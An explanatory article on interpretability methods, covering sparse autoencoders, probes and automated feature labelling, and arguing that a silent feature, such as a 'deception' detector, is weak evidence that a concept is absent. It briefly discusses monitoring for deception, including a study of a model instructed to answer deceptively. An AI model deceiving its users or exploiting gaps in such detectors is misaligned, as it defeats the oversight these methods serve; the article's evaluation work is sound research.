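# Does a silent feature mean an absent concept? Testing interpretability claims about what a model does not represent

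## What a feature is, and what it means for a concept to be present

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computations of neural networks to explain how they turn inputs into outputs. Much of the work is finding measurable units inside a model, called *features*, and matching them to *concepts*. A concept is a property that a person can name and check for, such as "text in Arabic script" or "the speaker is lying".

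Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Researchers usually focus on presence. They collect texts on which the feature is active, look for what those texts have in common, and label the feature accordingly. Absence gets less attention, but it matters a lot when someone uses a feature as a detector, for example by inferring from a silent "deception" feature that a model is not deceiving anyone. Whether that inference holds depends on how researchers obtain features, when a feature counts as silent, and what it means for a concept to be present.

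### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of *tokens* (words, fragments of words and special characters) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Most of the models in this research are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture step by step. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned for that token during training. A stack of *layers* then updates the vector at each position in the text. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a table of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and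 multiplies the results by a second table of weights. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the values of the *neurons*. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from text to text, while the weights stay fixed after training.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from that vector and adds the result back, a rule that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

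hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where hₗ is the vector after layer l and Fₗ is that layer's computation. The running sum is the *residual stream*. At the last layer it equals the embedding plus the contributions of all the layers, and the model converts this total into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers only add, information from an early layer can persist to the end. It can also sit in the stream without any later layer making use of it, which matters a good deal below.

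### How a sparse autoencoder works

Neurons look like the natural candidates for features, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get around this. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Their decomposition is

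x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector and b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, is how much of that direction the SAE adds to the sum. Bricken and colleagues call the entries of the dictionary features. Many later authors call them *latents* because "feature" already refers to several different ideas, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

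The encoder is the part of the SAE that computes the amounts:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

The vector eᵢ holds learned weights for latent i, and its dot product with x − b measures how far the activations point along eᵢ. The constant cᵢ shifts the result up or down. The number inside the outer brackets is the latent's *pre-activation*, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then forms the reconstruction x̂ from the formula above, and training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

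‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The squared distance penalises bad reconstruction. The sum, known as an L1 penalty, grows as latents become more active, so minimising it pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the L1 penalty relative to the squared distance.

This loss has no term for concepts or for the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that because their training doesn't use a latent's downstream effects, those effects can serve as a check afterwards. A latent exists because it helps reconstruct activations with few active latents, and someone labels it later.

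The rewriting is also incomplete. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The reconstructions were therefore missing something GPT-4 depends on, and no latent will fire for a concept that lies in the missing part. Some latents never fire at all, so their silence is no evidence about any concept. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays silent for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, and 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE.

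### When a latent counts as active

Whether a latent is silent depends on the SAE's activation rule as well as on the model, and three rules are common. With ReLU, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation is above zero. With TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, only the k largest latents on a token remain active; the version in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies ReLU first, then keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold θᵢ: pre-activations above θᵢ pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero.

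Suppose four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.7 on some token. ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with k = 1 leaves only the first, and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.0 for every latent leaves the first two. Whether the latent at 1.2 is active therefore depends on the SAE's design, even though its pre-activation is the same in each case. Under TopK it also depends on the other latents, since on another token 1.2 might be the largest pre-activation and the latent would stay active.

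JumpReLU uses a threshold above zero because weak pre-activations are often noise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a direction whose pre-activation is high when the feature is present and low, though not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through as false alarms, and JumpReLU removes them. But the threshold also removes faint true occurrences, because it cannot separate them from false alarms of the same size. The training loss for JumpReLU SAEs includes an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ for each active latent, regardless of the size of its activation. Training therefore pushes the threshold towards the point where dropping a borderline activation would increase the reconstruction error by λ, rather than the point where the concept begins. A latent can be silent simply because activating it would reduce the reconstruction error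 by less than λ.

### Probes

A *probe* approaches the matter from the other end. An SAE produces units that still need labels, whereas a probe starts from a concept that someone has already chosen. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one for whether it contains the concept, runs the model on them, and records the activations h at some layer. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from h. In the common linear case it computes

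p(concept) = σ(w · h + a)

where w is a learned direction, a is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test is how well it predicts labels for inputs that played no part in its training. A probe can take a single latent as its input too: Gao and colleagues fitted one to each latent, on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, to see whether their SAEs had recovered concepts that they expected to find.

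Probes can help check whether a silent latent means an absent concept, because they work directly on the model's activations, which the SAE reconstructs only imperfectly. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison by Kantamneni and others on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the model's own activations. They attribute this to information lost in the SAE's reconstruction.

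A successful probe establishes a correlation. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another encode linguistic properties that the task does not require. In synthetic tests, probes recovered some properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that one kind of classifier could not find the concept at one place in the model.

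### Three senses of presence

So "the concept is present" can mean at least three things. The concept can be *in the text*, which a person can check by reading. It can be *readable* from the model's activations, which a probe or a latent can indicate. Or it can be *used*, meaning the model's output depends on it.

The distinction between information that can be read from a model's activations and information the model uses is older than SAEs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's representation and measuring how much performance on the main task dropped, because finding the property there did not show whether it mattered to the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding that make the same distinction, namely that activations must carry information about a property and that the system must use that information to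 perform its task. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, adds an intermediate step, in which the information is in a usable format whether or not it is used. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but it needs much further processing before a linear decoder could extract that identity. Whether information is readable therefore depends on the decoder, and most interpretability work uses a linear one.

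A concept can be absent from a prompt but still be readable from the model's activations and used by the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The prompt doesn't name Texas, but a group of features labelled "Texas" was active inside the model. To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them and switched on California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento".

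These features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the computation of the feed-forward layers instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. The researchers performed the swap in the original model, however, so the evidence of use does not rest on the imitation alone. They obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) describe the opposite case, in which information is readable but unused. They trained a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image in place of tokens, to count black shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, but copying that patch's activations from a two-object image into the run on a one-object image left the answer at one. In the middle layers, the probe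 did poorly, but copying the activations of an object that appeared in both images changed the answer from one to two. This control over the answer was inexact, since with three objects, copying a single patch raised the answer from one to two but never to three. The model is also small and its images artificial, although the pattern held across 20 image pairs. The results still show that neither decodability nor causal influence guarantees the other.

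A study of a language model gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false statements deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by their alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both lists. Removing these shared latents flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing latents that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The 27% is less impressive because the shared latents were chosen partly for their effect on the answer, and on held-out statements the contrast shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe-only latents shifted the probe's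 output almost five times as much as the shared ones but flipped fewer answers, which is stronger evidence than the flip rates alone.

A model can even give the wrong answer when the right one can be read from its hidden state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports this for questions about causal direction, where a linear readout of the hidden state matched the evidence but the model's Yes/No output did not. The readout also had to reverse when the evidence was reversed, to check that it wasn't just picking up on wording.

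These distinctions change what counts as an error by a feature. If a character in a story lies and the model treats the lie as true, a "deception" feature that stays silent has missed something in the text, but it may accurately indicate the model's state, because the model represented no deception. Anyone who scores the feature against human labels of the text will record a miss whether or not the model represented the deception.

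### Signs and causes

Papers in this literature use "necessary" and "sufficient" in two senses, sometimes to describe a feature as a sign of a concept and sometimes to describe it as a cause of behaviour.

| | As a sign | As a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Whenever the feature fires, the concept is present | Supplying the feature is enough to produce the behaviour in the stated setting |
| Necessary | Whenever the concept is present, the feature fires | The behaviour fails when someone removes the feature |

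The inference from silence to absence needs the lower left cell. If the concept always makes the feature fire, then a silent feature means an absent concept. Sufficiency as a sign gives no such licence. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under the label "stop", its firing guarantees the word, but the word appears in countless sentences that leave the feature silent. (Their vocabulary can mislead here. They say that such a label has good recall and poor precision, because they score the label as a predictor of the feature. Scored as a detector of the word "stop", the feature has high precision and poor recall.)

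Showing that a feature can cause a behavior doesn't show that it is active whenever the concept is present, either. Peng and colleagues recall the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that Anthropic used to make a chatbot mention the bridge in all its answers. Adding the direction makes the model talk about the bridge, but this leaves open whether the direction is active on every text about the bridge. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues prefer descriptions of a component that cover both what activates it and what it does, and Bricken and colleagues ask that the two agree.

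Causal necessity comes closer, because a behaviour that could never occur without a feature would be absent whenever the feature was silent. But necessity is hard to test. Tiwari and colleagues remove a latent by subtracting its contribution fᵢdᵢ from the residual stream. When the latent is silent, that contribution is zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. This kind of experiment can show that a behaviour depends on a feature on inputs where the feature is active. Claims about inputs where it is silent need other evidence, starting with whether the concept or behaviour occurs there anyway.

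## Why examples of a feature firing cannot show what its silence means

Suppose a researcher labels a feature from the passages on which it fires most strongly, and all of them are about deception. The researcher then knows a good deal about what the feature's firing means. But the collection leaves out any passages about deception on which the feature stayed silent, and there could be none or thousands of those. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that activating examples show what a feature does but not what it fails to do.

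### Four kinds of passage

Take 10,000 passages, 100 of which contain some concept, and a feature that fires on 60 of those 100 and on 5 others:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Feature silent | 40 | 9,895 | 9,935 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Activating examples all come from the top row. They are enough to estimate *precision*, which is how often the concept is present when the feature fires (60/65, or 92%). *Sensitivity* is how often the feature fires when the concept is present (60/100, or 60%). Calculating it also requires the number of *misses*, the 40 passages at the lower left. *Negative predictive value* is how often the concept is absent when the feature is silent (9,895/9,935, or 99.6%), and it comes entirely from the bottom row.

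The top row puts no limit on the number of misses. If the feature missed 540 passages instead of 40, its sensitivity would be 10%, and if it missed none, its sensitivity would be 100%. The 65 activating examples would be the same in all three cases, and so would any label that someone wrote from them. Reading more activating examples improves the estimate of precision but not the estimate of sensitivity.

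### Base rates

The negative predictive value of 99.6% is mostly due to the concept's rarity, so it supports inferring absence from silence less than it appears to. Because 99% of the passages lack the concept, even a dead latent would have a negative predictive value of 99.0%.

The *likelihood ratio* of silence separates what the feature contributes from the base rate:

P(silent given concept) / P(silent given no concept) = (40/100) / (9,895/9,900) ≈ 0.40

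By Bayes' rule, a silent feature multiplies the odds that a passage contains the concept by this ratio, which means dividing them by about 2.5. For a passage picked at random, the probability falls from 1% to 0.4%. But people often consult a deception feature because they already suspect deception. If they put the probability at 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and silence reduces them to 0.4 to 1. The probability that the passage contains the concept is then still 0.4/1.4, or about 29%.

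A feature's firing can be strong evidence that a concept is present even if its silence is only weak evidence that the concept is absent. For this feature, the likelihood ratio of firing is (60/100) / (5/9,900), or about 1,190, which would raise a 50% prior probability that the concept is present to over 99.9%.

Since P(silent given no concept) cannot exceed 1, silence can divide the odds that the concept is present by at most 1/(1 − sensitivity). Lowering the probability from 50% to 1% therefore takes a sensitivity of about 99%. The calculation also assumes that the feature misses suspicious passages no more often than other passages containing the concept. If the suspicious passages are unusual, for instance because their lies are hard to spot, the miss rate could be higher, which would make silence even weaker evidence that the concept is absent.

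### How automated labelling works

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons automatically. The method, as described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), involves three models. The *subject* model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), contains the neurons. The *explainer*, GPT-4, reads passages along with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short label. The *simulator*, also GPT-4, uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of test passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

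Bills and colleagues ran the subject model on 50,000 passages and gave the explainer the 20 that activated the neuron most, because these led to better labels than random passages did. They reported scores on a "top-and-random" mixture, partly because neurons fire so rarely that a random sample contains few activations. OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in the model. Most scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

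*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less compute. In *detection* scoring, a language model reads a label and several passages and judges which passages make the feature fire. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model judges whether they fit the label. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, reasoning that a good label should separate the two. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), simulation and detection dominate current practice.

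These tests are partly circular. The label comes from activating passages, and a large part of the test is more activating passages. A label that fits one batch will tend to fit the next, whatever the feature does on other passages. The non-activating passages could correct for this, but only if some of them contain the concept, and researchers usually pick them at random.

### Why random negatives flatter a label

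In the example above, 40 of the 9,935 silent passages contain the concept, or about 1 in 250. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each label on ten random sequences and four that activate the feature. A random sample of ten silent passages has a 4% chance of including at least one that contains the concept. With 100 silent passages, the chance is about 33%.

Misses also have little effect on the score even when they appear in the test. Suppose a scorer recognises the concept perfectly and takes a detection test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages. It would be right on 92% of the firing passages and 99.6% of the silent ones, for an average of 96%. If the feature missed 540 passages instead of 40, its sensitivity would fall from 60% to 10%, but the average would fall by less than three points, to 93%.

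These misses could equally be called a label that is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group that developed detection scoring, notes that for the "don't stop" feature mentioned earlier, a simulator given the label "stop" could mark the word in every context and still get a high correlation, because the test contains few other uses of "stop". Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives cause this problem in detection too. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word, and the test can't show whether the feature responds to the word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest taking negatives from passages on which a similar feature fires. However, *Semantic Regexes* (2025) still describes activating examples plus random ones as the typical setup.

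A more direct check is to write new passages that fit the label and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, described as responding to web development instructions. None of the new passages activated the feature, which actually responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature was labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These cases show that a label can correctly describe the examples that activate a feature and still cover much text that doesn't activate it. *SAEExplainer* chose them to show the advantages of its own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

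### What the strongest examples leave out

The passages that activate a feature most strongly are not even representative of all the passages that activate it. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top examples with labels written from a random sample of all activating passages. The labels from top examples were more specific, and their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, while the random sample led to one that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. In detection scoring, the narrow label was 74% accurate and the broad one 93%.

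Precision measured on top examples can therefore be much higher than precision measured on all examples that activate the feature. As with JumpReLU's threshold, counting only strong activations as firing would narrow this gap but also cause more misses.

A broader sample doesn't always produce a better label. For a feature that responds to descriptions of food, the top examples led to a clear label with 89% accuracy. The random sample led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Paulo and colleagues attribute the vague label to the mix of examples, which kept the explainer from finding a pattern that was plain in the strongest ones.

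### An early test in both directions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether neurons fire on everything their labels describe and on nothing else. The test used 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels from Bills and colleagues had scored at least 0.8.

To look for misses, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label, put each in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To look for false alarms, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fit the label. They then checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest along with ambiguous cases.

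On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (sensitivity), and only 50% of the strings they fired on fit the label (precision). The paper swaps these names, as Gao and colleagues do, calling the 64% precision and the 50% recall. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003".

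They counted any activation above zero as firing. This tends to lower precision, since it includes the weak activations that the original scores mostly ignored, but it favors high sensitivity, since a higher threshold could only add misses. Even so, the neurons missed 36% of the strings. At that miss rate, a neuron's silence divides the odds that the concept is present by at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The 36% is specific to the phrases GPT-3.5 chose, and vague labels may explain some of the misses. Over 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues contain "related to", which leaves it unclear what they cover.

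Among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All of the scores were above 0.8, too narrow a range to reveal much correlation, but a high score did not guarantee an accurate label. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a neuron labeled "the years 2000 and 2001" that fires only on "2000". They describe the scoring set as five passages with top activations and five random ones, so the mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of passages do, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%, and otherwise the label can get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of its content.

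Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output, by copying their activations between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

### Later work on scoring

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether methods for scoring neuron labels penalize labels that are too broad. Their example is a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. All the pictures that activate it also fit the label "animal", so a method that checks only those pictures gives "animal" a perfect score, even if the neuron is silent on bears, monkeys and flamingos. For neurons with known concepts, they doubled the number of inputs marked as containing the concept by marking random others as well, then checked whether the score fell,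 as it should.

When Oikarinen and colleagues scored only strongly activating inputs, the score never fell. A correlation on a top-and-random sample fell for about 60% of neurons, while the same correlation on a uniform sample fell for 99.9%. The fault therefore lies in the sampling rather than in correlation itself, and they think it explains the gap that Huang and colleagues found. Accuracy also did badly, mainly on rare concepts, because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron, and these inputs dominate the score. Only five of the 18 measures tested passed both this test and a second one that removed half of the concept's inputs.

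The way researchers assemble a test can even reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents. In most of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle token was highlighted, regardless of the label, got 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and silent passages), compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the label. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were highlighted, and the rule's score drops to 88.0% if the highlights in the silent passages are placed at random. The language models also showed little sign of using this shortcut, although only a handful of passages could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that doesn't use the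 label, and counting it as evidence for the label only if it is higher.

Scores also depend on which passages happen to be in the sample. In van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the random draw of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on one small model, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Detection was more stable overall, but even there, the ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Someone who picks a feature because its label has a high score may be picking it largely by luck. (The choice of corpus matters too, and can change the labels themselves.)

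Newer labelling methods improve on single-attempt labels but still rely on examples of the feature firing. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into several concepts and repeatedly revises each label using feedback from the neuron's activations. This raises the scores, but the method still characterises the neuron by the texts that activate it strongly. Tian and colleagues instead measure sensitivity without writing a label.

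### Activating examples as a source of hypotheses

Researchers still have good reason to look at activating examples. Features fire so rarely that someone reading random text would hardly ever see one active, and a researcher needs some idea of what a feature responds to before testing it. Huang and colleagues accept that the labels they criticise can be useful for exploring hypotheses. OpenAI warned from the start that its labels only describe a correlation and that even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Activating examples sampled from the whole range of activation strengths also support conclusions about what it means when the feature fires.

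This defence is sound for hypotheses, but not for using the feature's silence as evidence. Using silence as evidence requires a sample of passages that contain the concept, chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on them. The sample can be fairly small. In the example above, someone reading silent passages at random would have to read about 250 to find one miss, whereas 100 passages known to contain the concept would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about ten percentage points.

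## Measuring how often a feature misses its concept

Building a test set for sensitivity requires deciding which inputs contain the concept, and mistakes in those decisions affect the result. If the test set includes an input without the concept, the feature's correct silence counts as a miss. If it leaves out one kind of input that contains the concept, the test won't detect misses on that kind. Researchers have built these test sets using written rules, language models that search a corpus, and language models that write new text.

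### Rules

Some concepts are simple enough for a short program to recognise. Bricken and colleagues wrote such rules, which they call proxies, for four features of their one-layer model. One of these features responds to Arabic script, and its rule gives each string s the score

log( P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) )

The score is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two likelihoods equals P(Arabic script | s) / P(Arabic script). The numerator is easy to find because Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode. It is 1 if all the characters in s come from those blocks and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. About 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, so an all-Arabic string gets a ratio of roughly 1/0.0013, or 770.

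By this rule, 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires are in Arabic script, rising to 98% when its activation is above 5. But in a random sample of text, Bricken and colleagues found five places where the feature did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, the main feature typically fires only on the second, and another feature fires on the first.

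The paper doesn't report the feature's sensitivity, but it does report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature and the rule over 40 million tokens. For a rare concept and two yes-or-no variables, correlation is approximately √(precision × sensitivity), so a correlation of 0.74 and a precision of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the strength of the feature's activations also affects the correlation. Still, the feature could miss about a third of Arabic tokens and have a correlation that the paper reasonably calls substantial.

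This test uses a rule as ground truth, and the rule can be too narrow or too broad. The rule for DNA sequences accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT", which contains a space. When the feature fired on such strings, the rule counted a false alarm. If the feature had been silent, the rule would have failed to count a real miss. The rule for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, was too broad. It accepted hexadecimal strings, which another feature handles, so it counted the base64 feature's silence on them as misses. The correlation in this case was only 0.38, which Bricken and colleagues attribute mostly to the rule, based on reading the cases where the rule and the feature disagreed.

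Few concepts allow such a rule. Bricken and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to analyse, and they say that even "text concerning fantasy games" would be hard to capture with a rule. A rule for deception would be even harder to write.

### Searching a corpus with a language model

A language model can recognise concepts that are too vague to detect with a rule. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a preliminary experiment that used this approach on four features the company had earlier presented as examples of what SAEs find in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each feature's concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. They kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and checked whether the corresponding feature fired on any token in them.

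The corpus contained too few relevant snippets to test one of the four features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The other three, for brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, stayed silent on most of the snippets highly relevant to them. Claude gave a 10 to a passage about the molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue, but the brain science feature did not fire on it. The tourist attraction feature missed a description of Angkor Wat. The test was lenient, because it counted a single active token anywhere in a snippet as a detection.

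Other features in the same SAE did better, though often by being less specific. The one that fired on the most brain science snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects in any field. A feature that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired on every tourism snippet rated 9 or 10, but missed some when the researchers lowered the cutoff. They also found features that fired on some of the text other features missed, such as one that fires close to the word "brain". They concluded that the sensitivity of a single feature is a poor measure of how well the whole SAE captures a concept.

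This method treats the language model's ratings as ground truth, and for rare concepts even a small share of wrong ratings can greatly distort the measured sensitivity. In the previous section's example, 100 of 10,000 passages contain the concept and the feature fires on 60 of them. Suppose the rater finds all 100 but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900. The test set grows to 199 passages, the feature is silent on nearly all of the added ones, and its measured sensitivity drops from 60% to about 30%.

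Raters disagree on more than 1% of passages. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' ratings with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The smaller GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o's rating on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those rated as clearly containing it, and only 45% of those rated as partially expressing it.

Anthropic had people spot-check the ratings, found that different versions of Claude mostly agreed, and used only the highest scores. Wrong ratings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the misses. Using only the highest scores also restricts the test to passages where the concept is central, so it provides little evidence about passing mentions.

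### Writing new text from a label

If a concept is too rare to find in a corpus, a language model can write examples of it. Huang and colleagues did this in the earlier test, where neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels. This method uses the generating model's understanding of the label as the ground truth. The researchers checked the generated text by hand, which can confirm that the text fits the label but not that the label describes the neuron accurately.

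This method most often goes wrong at the last step. Puri and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "under someone's belt" but is labelled "belt". It stays silent on text about belts, which looks like a failure of the feature even though the error is in the label. They found a group of SAE latents with this problem. The labels matched the natural text on which the latents fired but were too imprecise for writing new text that would activate them.

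Puri and colleagues measured this with a score called clarity, which compares a latent's activations on text written from its label with its activations on random text. A score of 0 means no separation between the two, and 1 means perfect separation. On an SAE with about 16,000 latents, average clarity was 0.43 with labels from Neuronpedia and 0.57 with labels the researchers wrote themselves. On an SAE with about 65,000 latents, the averages were 0.29 and 0.46. Changing the labels made at least as much difference as quadrupling the number of latents, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score is due to the latents rather than the labels.

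### Writing new text without a label

Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the label. For each latent, they search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate it and trim each to the activating token plus ten tokens on either side. They keep 15 of these snippets, ten with the strongest activations and five drawn at random with a preference for stronger ones. They then give GPT-4.1-mini the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and have it write ten new texts that share the snippets' common traits and vary in the same ways. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In preliminary tests, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

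To be tested, a latent must have at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of its own shortened snippets. Without the second requirement, a latent that needs a lot of preceding text would seem insensitive merely because the test texts are short.

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million latents from GemmaScope, Google's collection of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Of 10,000 latents sampled at random, 2,061 passed the filters. Most had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Tian and colleagues also gave each latent an interpretability score, using SAEBench's automated test of the latent's label. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (under 2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 latents, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so a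 good label makes high sensitivity somewhat more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

This method's ground truth is whether a text resembles the activating snippets, and Tian and colleagues had people check this. Annotators compared each text with several snippets that activated a latent and rated the resemblance without knowing where the text came from. All the latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated one of the 62 "unrelated". They rated all 16 texts written for a different latent "weakly related" or "unrelated", so they weren't rating every text as a close match.

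This is good evidence that most of the misses are not just bad test texts. But the samples are small, and the numbers are still consistent with a true gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups. Annotators may also overlook a detail of phrasing that a latent depends on, and so judge texts to be alike when the latent responds to only some of them. The texts it doesn't respond to are still misses for someone who relies on it as a detector.

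### How much weight the 6% can bear

Each score is based on only ten texts, so chance affects it. If the texts were independent, a latent that fires on 70% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. Some of the 82 latents could therefore be more sensitive than their scores suggest, and some latents with true sensitivities below 0.5 will have scored higher. Chance can't easily explain the 23 lowest scores, because such a latent would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries. But the ten texts were written in answer to one prompt and are not fully independent. Tian and colleagues found that pairs of them shared wording somewhat more often than pairs of real activating snippets did, so the scores are less certain than these calculations imply.

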